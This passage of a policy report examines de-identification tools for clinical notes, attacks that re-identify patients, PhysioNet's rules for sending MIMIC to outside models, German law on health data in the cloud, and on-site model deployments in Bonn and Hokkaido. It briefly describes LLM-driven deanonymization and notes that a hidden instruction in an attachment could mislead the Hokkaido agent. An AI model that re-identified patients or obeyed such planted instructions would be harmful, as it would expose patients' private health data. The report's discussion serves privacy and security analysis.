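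The identifiers that de-identification tools miss most often are specific to the hospital. In Texas, 61 of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 missed were of this kind, mainly the hospital's abbreviation and the names of its buildings. After the researchers added four such categories to the prompt, the number fell to 13. One tool in England found only 23.6% of phone numbers because the hospitals wrote internal extensions and pager numbers in their own format. After further training on local examples, it found 98.7%. A hospital therefore has to test a tool on its own notes rather than rely on figures published elsewhere.

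Occupations are another weak point of automated de-identification, and a rare one, such as lighthouse keeper, can identify a patient whose name has been removed. On Dutch-language hospital notes, the best model in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) found every patient name but only 72.7% of the text that gave someone's profession. The notes mentioned professions only 31 times, so the figure is rough.

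People miss identifiers too. The models in Texas removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them judged all 49 to be real identifiers. Published recall figures may therefore be too high, because they don't count identifiers that both the tool and the annotators missed.

A tool can reach high recall by deleting almost everything. In England, a small Llama model found 99% of identifiers, but identifiers made up only about 8% of what it removed. Another small model, Gemma, invented medical history, including an injury from a month earlier.

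A hospital that uses a cloud model to clean its notes must first send the model the identifiable versions. The researchers in Texas did this with Claude through Amazon's cloud, under a BAA that ruled out storage and training. A hospital with such a contract can already send identifiable notes to the model, so cleaning them first adds some protection but isn't what makes the transfer lawful. A hospital without one needs a tool that runs on site. Burkin's tool ran on a single workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card, which suggests that hardware is no longer much of an obstacle.

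### Re-identifying cleaned notes

The recall studies ask whether a tool removed what it should have. Others try to identify the patient from whatever is left.

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match de-identified notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to the right entries in a database of several thousand patients, which included details such as birth dates and addresses. After the best of three tools had masked the identifiers it recognized, the model still matched 9% of notes correctly. Some of those matches may have relied on identifiers the tool missed, so the 9% doesn't measure how well perfectly de-identified text protects patients. The researchers also chose notes rich in identifying details, which probably raised the figure.

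Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *Paradox of De-identification*, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, also in New York. They removed identifying details with Philter, a widely used tool, and trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the neighborhood was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They then looked up the patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common answers.

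Jiang and colleagues argue that better redaction can't remove the risk because it comes from the medical content itself. Their evidence is fairly good. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.6 at guessing the borough from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the cleaned note and 82.8 from the original, so removing the identifiers took away little of the information it used.

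The size of the danger is harder to judge. The attacker in this study already had the hospital's full patient database, and so had less need of the notes. Jiang and colleagues also estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed, by applying the 0.34% to 278 million Americans in cities. That step looks wrong, because a larger population would put more people in each matching group and make a random pick less likely to succeed. But their attacker used a small model and six crude facts. A modern model that could search the web for details such as a lighthouse reopening might be much better at identifying unusual patients.

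Two other pieces of evidence suggest that it would. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave 24 anonymized interviews with scientists to ordinary chatbots with web search, which linked six of the interviews to specific publications. More is publicly known about scientists than about most patients, so this rate wouldn't carry over to clinical notes. Palacios and colleagues cite a closer case, involving Washington State hospital discharge data with no names or addresses. Without a language model, researchers used news reports about 81 named patients to match 35 of them to their records.

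Clinicians who leave out the name when they ask a public chatbot about a patient face a related problem, because each detail they add reduces the number of people the description fits. Weatherhead and colleagues simulated this with 133,262 synthetic patients, revealing up to 11 facts one at a time, such as decade of age, ethnicity, main diagnosis and main drug. For 79.9% of the patients they sampled, the facts eventually matched fewer than five people in the database, typically after seven facts. To identify a patient this way, an attacker would still need the conversation and a patient database to compare it with.

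These studies are a strong argument against publishing cleaned notes, because anyone can try to identify the patients for as long as the file exists. They are a weaker argument against sending the notes to a model company that deletes them, has no patient database and has promised not to try to identify anyone. But in the Sichuan arrangement the company had signed no data processing agreement, so the patients' privacy depended much more on how well the notes were cleaned.

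### MIMIC and the rule on outside models

The best-known collection of de-identified notes is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) removes the identifiers to the Safe Harbor standard, and PhysioNet, a research data platform linked to the laboratory, distributes the records. The current series, MIMIC-IV, includes 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and more than 2.3 million radiology reports. Much of the research on clinical language models uses these notes because few hospitals release their own.

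MIMIC is no longer PHI under HIPAA, but PhysioNet still treats it as sensitive. Researchers have to complete a training course in human subjects research and sign a data use agreement. They may not share access with anyone else and must report any text that might identify a person. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), datasets and models derived from the records also count as sensitive. This caution is reasonable, since *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which builds a benchmark from MIMIC-IV, acknowledges that an unusual combination of diseases could still narrow down who a patient is.

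PhysioNet interprets the ban on sharing access to include sending the data through a company's programming interface, but it has allowed some cloud services. Its notice *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023, evidently updated later) suggested four options: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI cloud service, and Anthropic's Claude.

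PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 24, 2025) is stricter and appears to be the current rule. It no longer suggests any service by name and strongly recommends models that run locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that it stores nothing, and should also verify that it doesn't train on the data or let people review them. If they can't fully verify how a service handles data, they should not use it.

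PhysioNet gives three main reasons. Many services keep data by default, and some that advertise zero retention may still hold copies through internal logging or caching. Companies can change their terms without notice. PhysioNet also cannot check what any of them actually do.

De-identified notes can face tighter limits than identifiable ones. HIPAA lets a hospital with a business associate agreement (BAA) send a named patient's chart to a service that stores prompts for 30 days, but a researcher is not allowed to send a de-identified MIMIC note to the same service. The difference makes sense because the hospital is treating its own patient and its BAA binds the vendor, whereas the researcher is one of thousands of people around the world who hold a copy of MIMIC, often with no negotiated contract with the model company.

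Individual researchers can also find it hard to comply. A graduate student with an ordinary account is unlikely to be approved for zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic stores data from its strongest models for 30 days, so researchers can't use those models with MIMIC unless their institution qualifies for an exception. Newer designs that keep prompts in the customer's own storage might satisfy PhysioNet, but the 2025 notice predates them.

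### Has the rule changed which models researchers test?

No study seems to measure this, and individual papers differ. Burkin processed all the MIMIC text on one workstation and writes that data use agreements and institutional policies often bar hosted models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization*, published in November 2025, tested 16 models on 30,000 notes, using online interfaces for four GPT models and the largest DeepSeek model and a local server for the other 11. The work probably began under the earlier notice, so it shows that researchers could combine hosted and local models then, but not what they do now.

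The 2025 scoping review by Zhong and colleagues left out studies that used only public datasets such as MIMIC, on the assumption that these were already adequately de-identified, so it doesn't show how MIMIC-only studies ran their models. Its 464 studies still offer a rough comparison, since they used patient data that PhysioNet's rule does not cover. Of the 211 that clearly ran their models only in the cloud or only locally, 141 (67%) used some form of cloud and 70 ran them locally. ChatGPT appeared in 73.5% of all 464 studies, and the open-weight Llama models in 15.9%.

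Privacy concerns clearly did not stop most of these researchers from using commercial models. It is less clear that they had met the legal requirements, because 178 of the studies (38.4%) did not report whether they had taken effective steps to protect patients' information. If MIMIC studies turned out to use local models much more often, PhysioNet's rule would be a likely reason. Cost could be another, since running a commercial model on hundreds of thousands of notes is expensive.

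This comparison would now be fairly easy to make. In October 2026, PhysioNet (2026) began publishing lists of the papers that cite each dataset, so a reviewer could record which models the MIMIC papers used before and after September 2025 and compare them with the models used in papers on other hospital notes over the same period.

Restrictions on clinical text were slowing research before generative AI was in wide use. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 226 studies of cancer notes from that earlier period. The most commonly reported difficulty, in 39 studies, was restricted access to the notes. Local models don't help researchers who cannot get the notes, and PhysioNet warned in June 2026 that staffing changes would significantly delay applications for access.

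## Germany: federal, state and European rules on patient data in the cloud

A German hospital that wants to send clinical notes to a cloud model must comply with the GDPR, the criminal law on medical secrecy, usually a state hospital law, and section 393 of Book V of the Social Code, the statute on public health insurance. None of these bans the transfer outright, but together they are stricter than HIPAA, mainly because section 393 limits the countries where a cloud service may process the data.

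### What the GDPR requires

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data, with some exceptions. Hospitals mostly rely on the exception for diagnosis, treatment and the management of care, which does not require the patient's consent but applies only if the people responsible for the data have a duty of secrecy. Drafting a letter to the patient's family doctor fits this exception fairly well, but training a vendor's general model on the letter would not.

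The contract between the hospital, as controller, and the cloud company, as processor, resembles a HIPAA business associate agreement. The processor may act only on the hospital's documented instructions, must bind its staff to confidentiality and must delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also allow audits, which HIPAA leaves to negotiation.

A hospital will normally need a data protection impact assessment before it starts sending patient data to a cloud AI service, because Article 35 of the GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of health data. If the assessment shows a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, it has to consult the data protection authority.

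Sending data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) requires a further justification. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the hospital can use standard contractual clauses, a template that binds the recipient to European rules. In *Schrems II* (July 2020), the EU Court of Justice ruled that anyone using these clauses must check whether the other country's laws would prevent the recipient from complying with them. Remote access also counts as a transfer, so these rules apply when a support engineer in India opens a file stored in Frankfurt.

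Article 9 also allows member states to add conditions of their own for health data. Germany has added many.

### Medical secrecy

Under section 203 of the German Criminal Code, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without authority faces up to a year in prison or a fine. Until 2017 it was unclear whether letting an outside IT company see patient files was an offense. A reform that year allowed doctors to share secrets with people who assist in their work, as far as their task requires it. The doctor must make sure these helpers have promised secrecy, and the helpers commit an offense if they break that promise.

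The federation of private hospitals, BDPK (2026), counts a cloud provider and its staff as helpers in this sense, so the hospital needs a secrecy undertaking from the provider as well as a processor contract. Doctors may share only what the helper needs, much as under HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, but a German doctor who ignores this limit risks a criminal conviction.

### Sixteen states, and some churches

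Germany's states are responsible for hospitals, and most of their hospital laws include rules on patient data. Medtronic's *Datenverarbeitung und Landeskrankenhausgesetze* (2025) summarizes them state by state. Medtronic makes medical devices, some of which send scans to its servers, and it wants the state rules cut back.

North Rhine-Westphalia repealed its health data protection act on July 1, 2025, so hospitals there follow the GDPR, federal law and the state's general data protection act. Lower Saxony has also dropped its rules on how hospitals handle patient data. Other states restrict hospitals' use of outside processors. Saarland requires hospitals to justify using one and to submit the contract to the data protection authority and the hospital regulator. Thuringia requires advance notice. Saxony-Anhalt requires hospitals to tell patients about the processor beforehand and let them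 object. In Schleswig-Holstein, hospitals must pseudonymize the data if the processor can do its work with pseudonymized data.

Mecklenburg-Vorpommern is the only state in Medtronic's summary with a clear restriction on foreign processors, although Berlin also sets conditions for sending data abroad. A hospital in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern may use a processor outside Germany only if the patient has expressly consented or the processor's home country imposes statutory duties of secrecy. Medtronic complains that the law does not specify what kind of duty would qualify.

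Germany's many church-run hospitals follow the churches' own data protection law instead of some of these rules. Each state's data protection authority also interprets the rules for itself. Medtronic reports that contracts, consent forms and procedures have to be renegotiated with each hospital, but gives no figures for the time or money this takes.

BDPK calls the state laws a patchwork and the greatest obstacle to uniform digital systems. It says, for example, that Mecklenburg-Vorpommern might allow a cloud-based record system if the data are pseudonymized, while Hesse applies stricter or different requirements. Medtronic reviewed the laws one by one and found no special requirements for data processing in Hesse, so BDPK's example seems to be a poor one, although the state laws do differ.

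### Section 393 and the C5 attestation

Section 393 has applied since July 2024 to hospitals, doctors' practices, public health insurers and their processors when they use a cloud service for health data. Its main conditions are:

1. The processing takes place in Germany, elsewhere in the EEA, in Switzerland, or in another country with an adequacy decision.
2. The "data-processing body" has an establishment in Germany.
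3. That body has a current C5 attestation, an auditor's report that its service meets the criteria of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).
4. The hospital carries out the security measures that the auditor's report assigns to the customer, and takes appropriate measures of its own.

The most practical guide is *C5-Testat / § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), by the medical technology association BVMed and the law firm CMS. Since July 2025, § 393 SGB V has required a C5 type 2 attestation, in which an auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically six or twelve months. A cloud provider without one can temporarily use another certificate, such as the international security standard ISO 27001, if it documents the gaps, plans to close them within 12 months and obtains the C5 attestation within 24 months.

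The C5 attestation requirement applies to every cloud service in the chain. If a software company sells a letter-writing tool that runs on Microsoft's cloud, both companies need an attestation. This probably matters more for small AI vendors than for the large cloud companies, which already have C5 reports for many of their services.

Section 393 does not normally apply to servers that a hospital runs in its own network or to treatment outside the public insurance system, which covers about nine in ten Germans. A hospital could in theory apply looser rules to its privately insured patients, but few would want to run two systems on one ward.

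C5 criteria cover areas such as access control, encryption, incident response and how the provider handles requests from investigators. However, an attestation does not stop a foreign court from making such a request.

### The US adequacy decision and the CLOUD Act

The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two general arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. It rejected the second, Privacy Shield, in *Schrems II* because US intelligence agencies had broad powers over foreigners' data and Europeans had no effective legal remedy. President Biden responded in 2022 with new limits on surveillance and a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The European Commission adopted a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on July 10, 2023. It covers only US companies that have certified their compliance, which the large cloud companies had done as of October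 2025, according to BVMed.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the decision, arguing among other things that the new review court was not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on September 3, 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice that October. The appeal still seems to be pending.

The General Court judged the decision on the facts of 2023. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without a quorum. The Commission had relied on this board to check that intelligence agencies followed the new limits. The dismissals may not decide the appeal, but they give the Commission a reason to review its decision and would strengthen a new challenge.

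The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid warrant or order in a criminal investigation, wherever the data are stored. A US court can therefore order an American company to hand over hospital data it controls on a server in Frankfurt. The GDPR restricts the company from complying unless the request rests on an international agreement or there is another ground for the transfer, so the company could have to break one law or the other.

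In June 2025 a director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that no such case had occurred. The French dispute over hosting the national Health Data Hub with Microsoft involved the same concern.

US investigators would rarely have reason to seek a German discharge letter, and they would need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain the text of messages. Intelligence agencies have wider powers over foreigners' data. The amount of data at risk also depends on how much the provider stores, so zero data retention (ZDR) may matter more to a German hospital than the location of the server.

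### Three readings of "processing in"

Section 393 allows processing only "in" the permitted countries, and there are at least three ways to read this.

On the loosest reading, only the location of the computers matters. That reading is hard to defend because the GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting data, and someone who reads a file in Manila is consulting it there.

BVMed interprets the rule as also covering actual access to data, so a subcontractor in India, Malaysia or China may not open health data stored in Frankfurt, even under standard contractual clauses. It may see other data, such as a doctor's name.

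The strictest reading, which BDPK reports and opposes, excludes a service if access from a country without an adequacy decision is possible even in theory. Supporters of this reading can point out that the GDPR's definition of processing includes "making available", and that section 393 leaves out the contractual clauses that the GDPR would otherwise let a hospital rely on. Almost any global cloud company would fail this test, because it has engineers in many countries and can rarely prove that none of them could reach a given server.

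BVMed's reading is the most convincing. In ordinary language, data are not processed outside the permitted countries if nobody there can open them without breaking the provider's access controls. The strictest reading would also go further than the data protection authorities did on the GDPR. In January 2023 the conference of Germany's federal and state authorities (DSK) decided that the mere risk of a foreign parent company ordering its European subsidiary to hand over data does not amount to a transfer. It added that this risk can still make the subsidiary an unreliable processor, and the hospital has to assess this case by case.

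The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe reached a similar result in a hospital case in September 2022. Two municipal hospital companies in southwestern Germany had sought bids for software to manage patients' discharge. In July, a procurement tribunal had excluded a bidder that used the Luxembourg subsidiary of an American cloud company, because the American parent might gain access to the data. The court overturned that decision. It held that the hospitals could rely on the bidder's binding promise to process the data only in Germany and did not have to assume that the subsidiary would follow unlawful orders. The ruling is older than section 393, so it is persuasive but doesn't settle how to read the newer law.

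The strictest reading currently excludes a service only if staff in a country without an adequacy decision could reach the data. Access from the United States does not exclude a service, because the US adequacy decision covers certified companies. If the Court of Justice annulled that decision, processing in the United States would immediately become unlawful under section 393, and contractual clauses could not be used instead. A hospital using an American company's servers in Frankfurt would then have to stop under the strictest reading, but on BVMed's reading it could continue as long as nobody opened the data from the United States.

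### Worked example: an American model in Frankfurt

Suppose two city-owned hospitals, one in Cologne and one in Rostock, each want to use an American cloud company's language model to draft letters to patients' family doctors. The model runs in the company's Frankfurt data center. The contract is with the company's Irish subsidiary, and the company also has a German subsidiary.

Under the GDPR, both hospitals can rely on the exception for treatment. Each signs a processor contract that rules out training AI on its records, carries out an impact assessment, involves its data protection officer and lists the cloud company as a recipient in its privacy notice. If engineers in the United States might see the text while fixing a fault, the hospital checks that the cloud company's American parent is on the list of certified companies.

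To protect medical secrecy, each hospital obtains an undertaking that covers the provider's staff and subcontractors. It sends the notes from the current admission and adds older records only where the letter needs them.

The two hospitals face different state laws. North Rhine-Westphalia no longer has special rules on hospital data, so the Cologne hospital has nothing more to do at this step. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the Rostock hospital has to document the categories of data, involve the data protection officer and show that outside processing is cheaper or avoids disruption to its work. The provider may store the data for more than three months only on separate media, but a 30-day monitoring log would not breach that rule. Without the patient's express consent, only people bound by section 203 may process the data at the provider.

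The Irish contract creates the hardest problem for Rostock. The hospital must either ask each patient for consent or show that Irish law binds the processor to statutory secrecy. The GDPR applies in Ireland and binds processors to confidentiality, but it is uncertain whether the state meant this kind of duty. The hospital could ask the state's data protection authority, or ask the cloud company to sign through its German subsidiary. Using the subsidiary might solve the problem by changing only the contracting party, which suggests that the rule does little for patients in a case like this one.

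Both hospitals then have to comply with section 393. Frankfurt is a permitted location, but the programmers must choose a deployment that keeps processing in Germany or Europe, which rules out options such as Azure's "Global" deployment. The German subsidiary probably satisfies the establishment requirement, since BVMed considers that a German company in the same group can count as the contract partner's establishment. Each hospital also has to check that the C5 report lists the model service itself, because an attestation for the company's storage service does not cover a new model.

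Finally, if the provider's reviewers may read flagged prompts when monitoring for misuse, the hospital has to know where those reviewers work. Some of OpenAI's content moderators are based in the Philippines, which has no adequacy decision. A German hospital buying directly from OpenAI would therefore need an arrangement that prevents moderators there from reading its letters.

Both hospitals can probably go ahead, though Rostock has more requirements to meet and less certainty that it has met them. The rules alone therefore don't explain why University Hospital Bonn, also in North Rhine-Westphalia, chose to run its models on site.

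### What the private hospitals want changed

BDPK represents more than 1,000 private hospitals and rehabilitation clinics. In June 2026 it asked the government to rewrite section 393. Fresenius, the health group that owns Germany's largest private hospital chain, entered the same aim in the Bundestag's lobby register four days later, as Fresenius' *Rechtssichere Cloud-Nutzung im Gesundheitswesen* (2026) shows. The main proposals are these:

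| Section 393 now | BDPK's proposal | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EEA and Switzerland, only countries with an adequacy decision | Any country the GDPR's transfer rules allow | Contractual clauses could justify access from India |
| The data-processing body needs an establishment in Germany | It or an affiliated company needs one in the EU | An Irish subsidiary would be enough |
| "Data-processing body" has no definition | The company that runs and directly controls the infrastructure | A software firm building on another company's cloud might not need its own C5 attestation |
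| No stated link to the GDPR's security article | Meeting section 393 counts as adequate security under the GDPR | Hospitals would have a defense if an authority criticized their security |

BDPK also wants the new version to override the state hospital laws. It thinks section 393 may already do so, but acknowledges there is no settled case law.

BDPK argues that the GDPR harmonizes data protection across the EU, so Germany can be stricter only where the GDPR permits it. It says section 393 is not one of the extra conditions for health data that Article 9 allows, because the section regulates how hospitals process data and not whether they may. This distinction looks weak, because Article 9 refers to "further conditions, including limitations", and a rule on which countries may process health data is naturally described as a limitation. BDPK has a stronger objection to the requirement of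 a German establishment, which treats a Dutch or French cloud company worse than a German one within the EU's single market.

BDPK argues on practical grounds that German hospitals need American models. It writes that European companies do not currently offer language models of the necessary quality, and that hospitals cannot separate the leading models from the American clouds they run on, but it gives no test results for either point. The second point is true of models whose developers keep them closed, but an open-weight model can run on a German company's servers or, as in Bonn, on the hospital's own. The quality needed also depends on the task. Groningen's tool, whose summaries matched the physicians' in blinded scoring, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A hospital that wants letters drafted needs a model of about that quality in German, and it is far from clear that only American companies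 can supply one. BDPK's case is stronger for harder tasks, such as analyzing a whole chart for overlooked risks.

BDPK also argues, plausibly, that large cloud companies protect data better than a single hospital can. In September 2020 ransomware shut down the systems of University Hospital Düsseldorf, which had to turn emergency patients away for almost two weeks. The argument supports moving the record system to the cloud, but a hospital that keeps its records on its own servers and sends extracts to a cloud model remains exposed to the same kind of attack, and another company also holds some of its data.

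BDPK acknowledges that the uncertainty comes less from cloud use being unlawful than from unclear and inconsistent rules. It claims that this delays modernization, in some cases by years, but names no delayed project. Its members also have more to gain than most from uniform rules, because hospital chains operate in several states.

### The data protection authorities' case

The authorities require a controller to be able to prove that it complies with the GDPR. In November 2022 the DSK concluded that organizations using Microsoft 365 could not do so, because the contract did not make clear how Microsoft used the data for its own purposes. If an authority accepted a hospital's reliance on such a contract, it would be letting the hospital give up control that the law requires it to keep.

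They also have a technical argument, which is especially strong for language models. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, considered cloud services that need unencrypted data in countries whose governments have excessive powers to access it. The board could not find any technical measure that would protect the data. A language model needs the decrypted note, so a key held by the hospital doesn't protect the note as it would protect a backup. Confidential computing may eventually weaken this argument.

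BDPK's proposal to replace section 393's country list with the GDPR's general rules has a serious weakness. If the US adequacy decision fell, hospitals would have to rely on contractual clauses, which the authorities would probably reject for a model running in the United States. The looser wording would mainly reduce hospitals' uncertainty about what section 393 means and help them use support staff in countries whose governments are less of a concern.

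In its May 2024 guidance on AI, the DSK prefers closed systems, in which the data stay within a defined group of users and the provider does not reuse them. A contracted cloud service could plausibly qualify if the provider neither trains on the data nor has people review them. The authorities' position is therefore best understood as a demand for proof and control. It is reasonable for the hospital to carry the burden of proof, because patients seldom choose a hospital for its software and a leaked diagnosis cannot be made secret again.

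Inconsistency weakens the authorities' position. In November 2025 Hesse's data protection commissioner concluded, after negotiations with Microsoft, that organizations in the state could use Microsoft 365 lawfully. The finding was conditional and followed changes by Microsoft, so it doesn't prove that the 2022 assessment was wrong. But a hospital in another state can't be sure its authority would agree. Medtronic proposes that an approval in one state should count in all, which would reduce this problem without lowering the standard of protection.

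### What the draft act would do

BDPK hoped to achieve its aims through the Data and Digital Innovation Act for Health (GeDIG). The July 9 version of the German Federal Government's *Draft Data and Digital Innovation Act for Health* (2026) implements the EU's regulation on a European Health Data Space, under which member states will begin exchanging certain categories of patient records in 2029. It also introduces electronic referrals, extends the national electronic patient record, widens research access to health data and lets insurers test new uses of data in regulatory sandboxes.

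Its overview of measures mentions no change to the cloud rules. In its comments on the act, BVMed complained that Germany would keep its own separate rules in section 393, so companies working across Europe would still need national certificates that other countries do not recognize.

Hospitals do not all share BDPK's priorities. In May the German Hospital Federation (DKG), which represents hospitals of every ownership type, published its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Gesundheit* (2026). None of the statement's 14 headings on the draft, or its four on further changes the federation wants, concerns section 393. The federation's main complaint is that the act would impose new digital duties without funding them. This is modest evidence that section 393 is not the main obstacle for German hospitals, although the federation was responding to a draft that did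 not touch the section.

In *Digital integrierte Versorgungsplattformen, Telemedizin und Künstliche Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question, the German government (Bundesregierung) credits the C5 requirement, among other rules, with making hospital computing more resilient. It also announces a planned cybersecurity program worth €1.83 billion.

GeDIG might still indirectly help hospitals use language models. It would require hospitals to keep patient data in interoperable formats and software makers to support those formats. German hospitals with older systems are likely to have as much trouble extracting usable data as Stanford had with ChatEHR.

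The cabinet adopted the bill on July 15, 2026, according to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Digitalisierung*. In September, committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, criticized its deadlines and its plan for a digital assessment of patients' needs, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *GeDIG* (2026). The bill does not require the Bundesrat's consent, according to a legislative timetable from the health insurer Barmer (2026), so the Bundesrat cannot block it. The Bundestag held a hearing on October 14, and the industry group Pharma Deutschland commented on it the same day in *Digitalgesetz schafft wichtige Grundlagen für eine bessere Gesundheitsversorgung* (2026). No final vote appears to have followed by early December. The Bundestag could still add BDPK's wording, but until it does, a hospital planning a cloud project must follow the current section 393.

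## Bonn and Hokkaido: hospitals that run the model themselves

University Hospital Bonn built its own service, although it could probably have met the German rules with a contracted cloud model. Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo, Japan, built one in 2026 with a larger model. Both keep patient text inside the hospital network and have published fairly detailed accounts of their systems.

### Bonn: a server with no route to the internet

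Bonn's server has eight graphics processors with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The team fit the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 into that memory by using a compressed version that stores each parameter less precisely.

Staff reach the model through a chat page in their browser. A gatekeeper program accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. Behind it, the chat software and the model sit on a second network that can connect only to a few fixed addresses inside the hospital, such as the directory that checks staff logins. The server's firewall enforces these limits, so a fault in the chat software cannot lift them.

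Automated tests check that the isolation works. They try to reach public internet addresses from inside each component, compare the firewall's rules with the intended ones, and confirm that the software shuts itself down if a forbidden outbound route opens. The team can repeat the tests after every update. A separate monitor checks for outside connections while the system runs.

Nowak and colleagues accept the usual objection to such projects, that a hospital's own server is not automatically safer than a cloud company's. Besides the risk from open-source components, a downloaded model file could contain malicious code, and attackers could steal passwords or break in through the chat page. The team therefore assumed that an attacker was already inside and concentrated on stopping data from leaving.

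This protects well against theft over the network. It protects less against a dishonest administrator who can read the stored chats, or against ransomware that locks the hospital's files without copying them, as happened in Düsseldorf. The project's own team wrote the tests, but the hospital's security officer also carried out a live audit, and the code is public, so other hospitals can check it. The monitor detected no outside connections during a one-week pilot, but that is little evidence of how the system would hold up under attack.

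The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, the same period for which Anthropic keeps prompts sent to its strongest models, but in Bonn the hospital holds the copy. The compliance department concluded that the hospital is a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act, not a "provider", so its duties concern how staff use the system rather than how the model was built. The works council's ban on monitoring staff through usage statistics may be one reason Bonn has not published adoption figures like Duke's.

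### A week with 22 radiologists

In the July 2025 pilot, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, could use ten ready-made prompts whenever they thought one would help. Afterward they rated each prompt they had used from 0 to 10 and reported any critical errors, meaning invented, missing or wrong statements that could harm a patient if uncorrected.

| Task | Radiologists who used it | Median quality rating | Users who saw a critical error |
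|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Guideline recommendations | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for the patient | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Reviewing a report's content | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Writing a report's conclusion | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |

The model did best when it only had to rework text the radiologist had supplied, and worst when it had to draw its own conclusion from the findings. Suggested diagnosis codes saved little time because checking a code took about as long as looking it up. The counts probably understate the errors, since nobody independently reviewed the output and radiologists could report only the mistakes they noticed.

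The pilot did not test a cloud model, so it does not show whether Bonn got worse results by running its model in-house. A cloud model might well have struggled with the same tasks.

The radiologists gave the system a median of 10 for stability, 9 for ease of use and 7 for speed. Answers typically began after about three seconds and continued at 25 tokens a second, so a 300-word letter would take roughly 16 seconds, plus any time the model spent reasoning first. Nowak and colleagues attribute the lower speed rating to an older type of server with slow connections between its processors. They suggest that newer open-weight models of about 120 billion parameters, which often fit on one or a few processors, would run much faster on the same machine.

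Bonn now offers the service permanently to more than 10,000 employees. The pilot is weak evidence that one server can support that many, because the server received at most 40 requests an hour and never handled more than two at once.

### Hokkaido: a trillion parameters on one machine

Hokkaido's platform, LLENS, has run on the hospital's closed network since September 14, 2026. It also uses a single server with eight graphics processors, but these are newer and larger, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Its model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about one trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

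Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, compared three open-weight models on Japan's national medical licensing examination. The scores were close, with Kimi K2.6 at 480 out of 500 on the 2026 exam, GLM-5.1 at 481 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 475. They chose Kimi because it can read images, which the hospital needs for scanned forms, and leaves enough memory for long documents and several users at once.

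Bonn built a chat service, whereas LLENS is an agent, a model that can use tools and carry out a task in several steps. It searches a library of 7,954 files of hospital manuals, billing rules and clinical guidelines, runs code in a sealed workspace, and returns charts and documents. The workspace cannot download anything, so the developers had to install every statistics and file-conversion package in advance. A malicious instruction hidden in an attachment could still mislead the model, but it could damage only files that the user has permission to change.

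The team wrote 180 questions to test document search, using Anthropic's Claude for the first drafts. This did not break the hospital's rule about patient data, because the questions concerned manuals and guidelines. The model answered 10.7% correctly with no documents, 81.3% when a conventional search gave it ten passages, and 97.2% when it could search and read for itself. Nearly all of the improvement over conventional search came from questions that required filtering or counting across many files, where accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.8%. The people who wrote the questions had also built the library, so the test may overstate the system's accuracy.

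LLENS is also faster than Bonn's service. A single user gets about 120 tokens a second, and 16 simultaneous users would get about 57 each.

LLENS's main limitation is that it cannot yet read the electronic health record. Staff have to export a patient's data to a file and attach it, much as clinicians at Stanford had to paste text into SecureGPT before ChatEHR existed. The team plans to connect the record database first, then the laboratory, imaging and pharmacy systems. The team has published no results on real patients. Its five demonstrations, which included transcribing a scanned referral letter and grading side effects of chemotherapy, used synthetic data. The team ran each one once, and the runs took between 20 seconds and almost five minutes. Enda also founded the company that co-developed the platform's web application.

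The Hokkaido model runs inside the hospital's own network, so nobody has to approve a transfer to an outside company, but it still has no access to patient records. This weakens the idea that privacy rules are what prevents models from using them.

### What Japan's guidelines require

Enda and colleagues write that the hospital cannot use external cloud services because it processes patient data only inside its closed network. Most Japanese hospitals keep their record systems on site, on networks separate from the internet. National guidelines have encouraged this but do not require it.

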